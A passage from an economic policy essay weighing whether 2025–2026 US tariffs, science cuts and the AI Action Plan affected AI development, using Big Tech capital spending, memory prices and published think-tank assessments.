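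Recent accounts contain evidence for both limits. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which is a supply problem. It also reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the money left after operating costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year. Free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026.

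Despite negative cash flow, the largest companies currently seem to be limited more by supply than by money, which is another reason to think the short-run effect is small. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company could fund its plan, and Google had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September. Both companies would presumably have been more cautious if they expected trouble borrowing.

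### What the spending boom can and can't show

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had about $410 billion in capital spending in 2025. After the first quarter, they planned about $725 billion for 2026, an increase of 77%, and by October their plans totaled $720–740 billion. This growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that federal policy was stifling AI development, but it doesn't show that policy helped.

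Nobody knows what the companies would have spent under the old policies. Demand for AI was growing fast enough to explain a boom by itself, and the policies' effects are too small to distinguish from the effect of that demand. The 4.1% saving in the high case would be worth about $30 billion at this level of spending. Fitzgerald shows that the companies raised their plans for 2026 by some $80–100 billion between January and October, with no tax change close to that size.

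Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that memory will make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, contract prices for the main type of memory nearly doubled in the first quarter, and TrendForce expected them to rise another 58–63% in the second. Together, these increases would more than triple the price in six months.

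If TrendForce's share applies to these four companies, memory accounts for about $340 billion of the $725 billion. If the average price of memory merely doubled between 2025 and 2026, the companies' spending would be about $555 billion at 2025 prices, an increase of 35% rather than 77%. The doubling is only an illustration, and TrendForce's forecast may be too high. Still, TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) also finds that shortages, particularly of memory, were forcing companies to raise their spending plans.

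A tariff could inflate the spending figures in the same way. If companies paid a 15.6% surcharge and built what they had planned, their reported spending would rise by 15.6% without any extra compute.

Early purchases can also mislead, because they make one year look better and may leave less to buy in the next. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026), companies made some of their 2026 purchases early because they expected prices to rise later in the year.

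The figures are also a poor measure of frontier development. Amazon's cloud business spent $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total for the third quarter. Much of the cloud companies' equipment serves customers who don't train models, and some of it is abroad. The figures include OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly, through the chips they rent.

Some new capacity may be missing from the totals. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying to lease the sites in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's share will appear in its reported capital spending.

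### Published verdicts

Most published assessments are negative, and many come from people with a stake in the policies they criticise. Venkatasubramanian and other former Biden officials argued in August 2025 that hostility towards other governments would make foreign customers reluctant to buy American AI. That could leave developers with less revenue to spend on compute, but OpenAI's annualised revenue has since tripled. They also warned about research and energy, but those warnings concern later years and can't be judged yet.

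Philip Luck of CSIS wrote the same month that trade policy "undermines rather than supports" the administration's main industrial priorities. CSIS later accepted money from CCIA for a longer study of the subject. Luck was responding to a 100% chip duty that has not taken effect. His concern for small AI labs has held up better than his warning about the buildout overall.

Raj Korpan concluded in a Brookings article that cutting NSF undermines the AI strategy "before it starts". NSF has still carried out part of its work under the plan. The Wilson Center reports that NSF's programme for sharing computing resources has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. But access to computers can't make up for missing grants, because it doesn't pay doctoral students' salaries.

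Just Security called the plan's silence on immigration a critical omission. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reported that some experts thought other White House policies could derail parts of the plan. Both judgements came before most of the exemptions and court rulings that protected developers.

The industry group CCIA says that a 25% duty, which is not in force, would put about $900 billion of planned investment and 474,000 jobs at risk between 2027 and 2031. CCIA's members would pay the duty, and the estimate does not cover the effects of existing policies.

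The Wilson Center's audit is the most favourable independent assessment. The Center credits the administration with significant progress because agencies have acted on most of the Action Plan's recommendations, and it blames the lack of finished infrastructure on how hard it has become to build in America. That explanation is plausible, but making construction easier was one of the plan's main promises. The Center also audited only the Action Plan, so it didn't weigh that progress against the tariffs, visa limits and science cuts. The administration doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the net effect.
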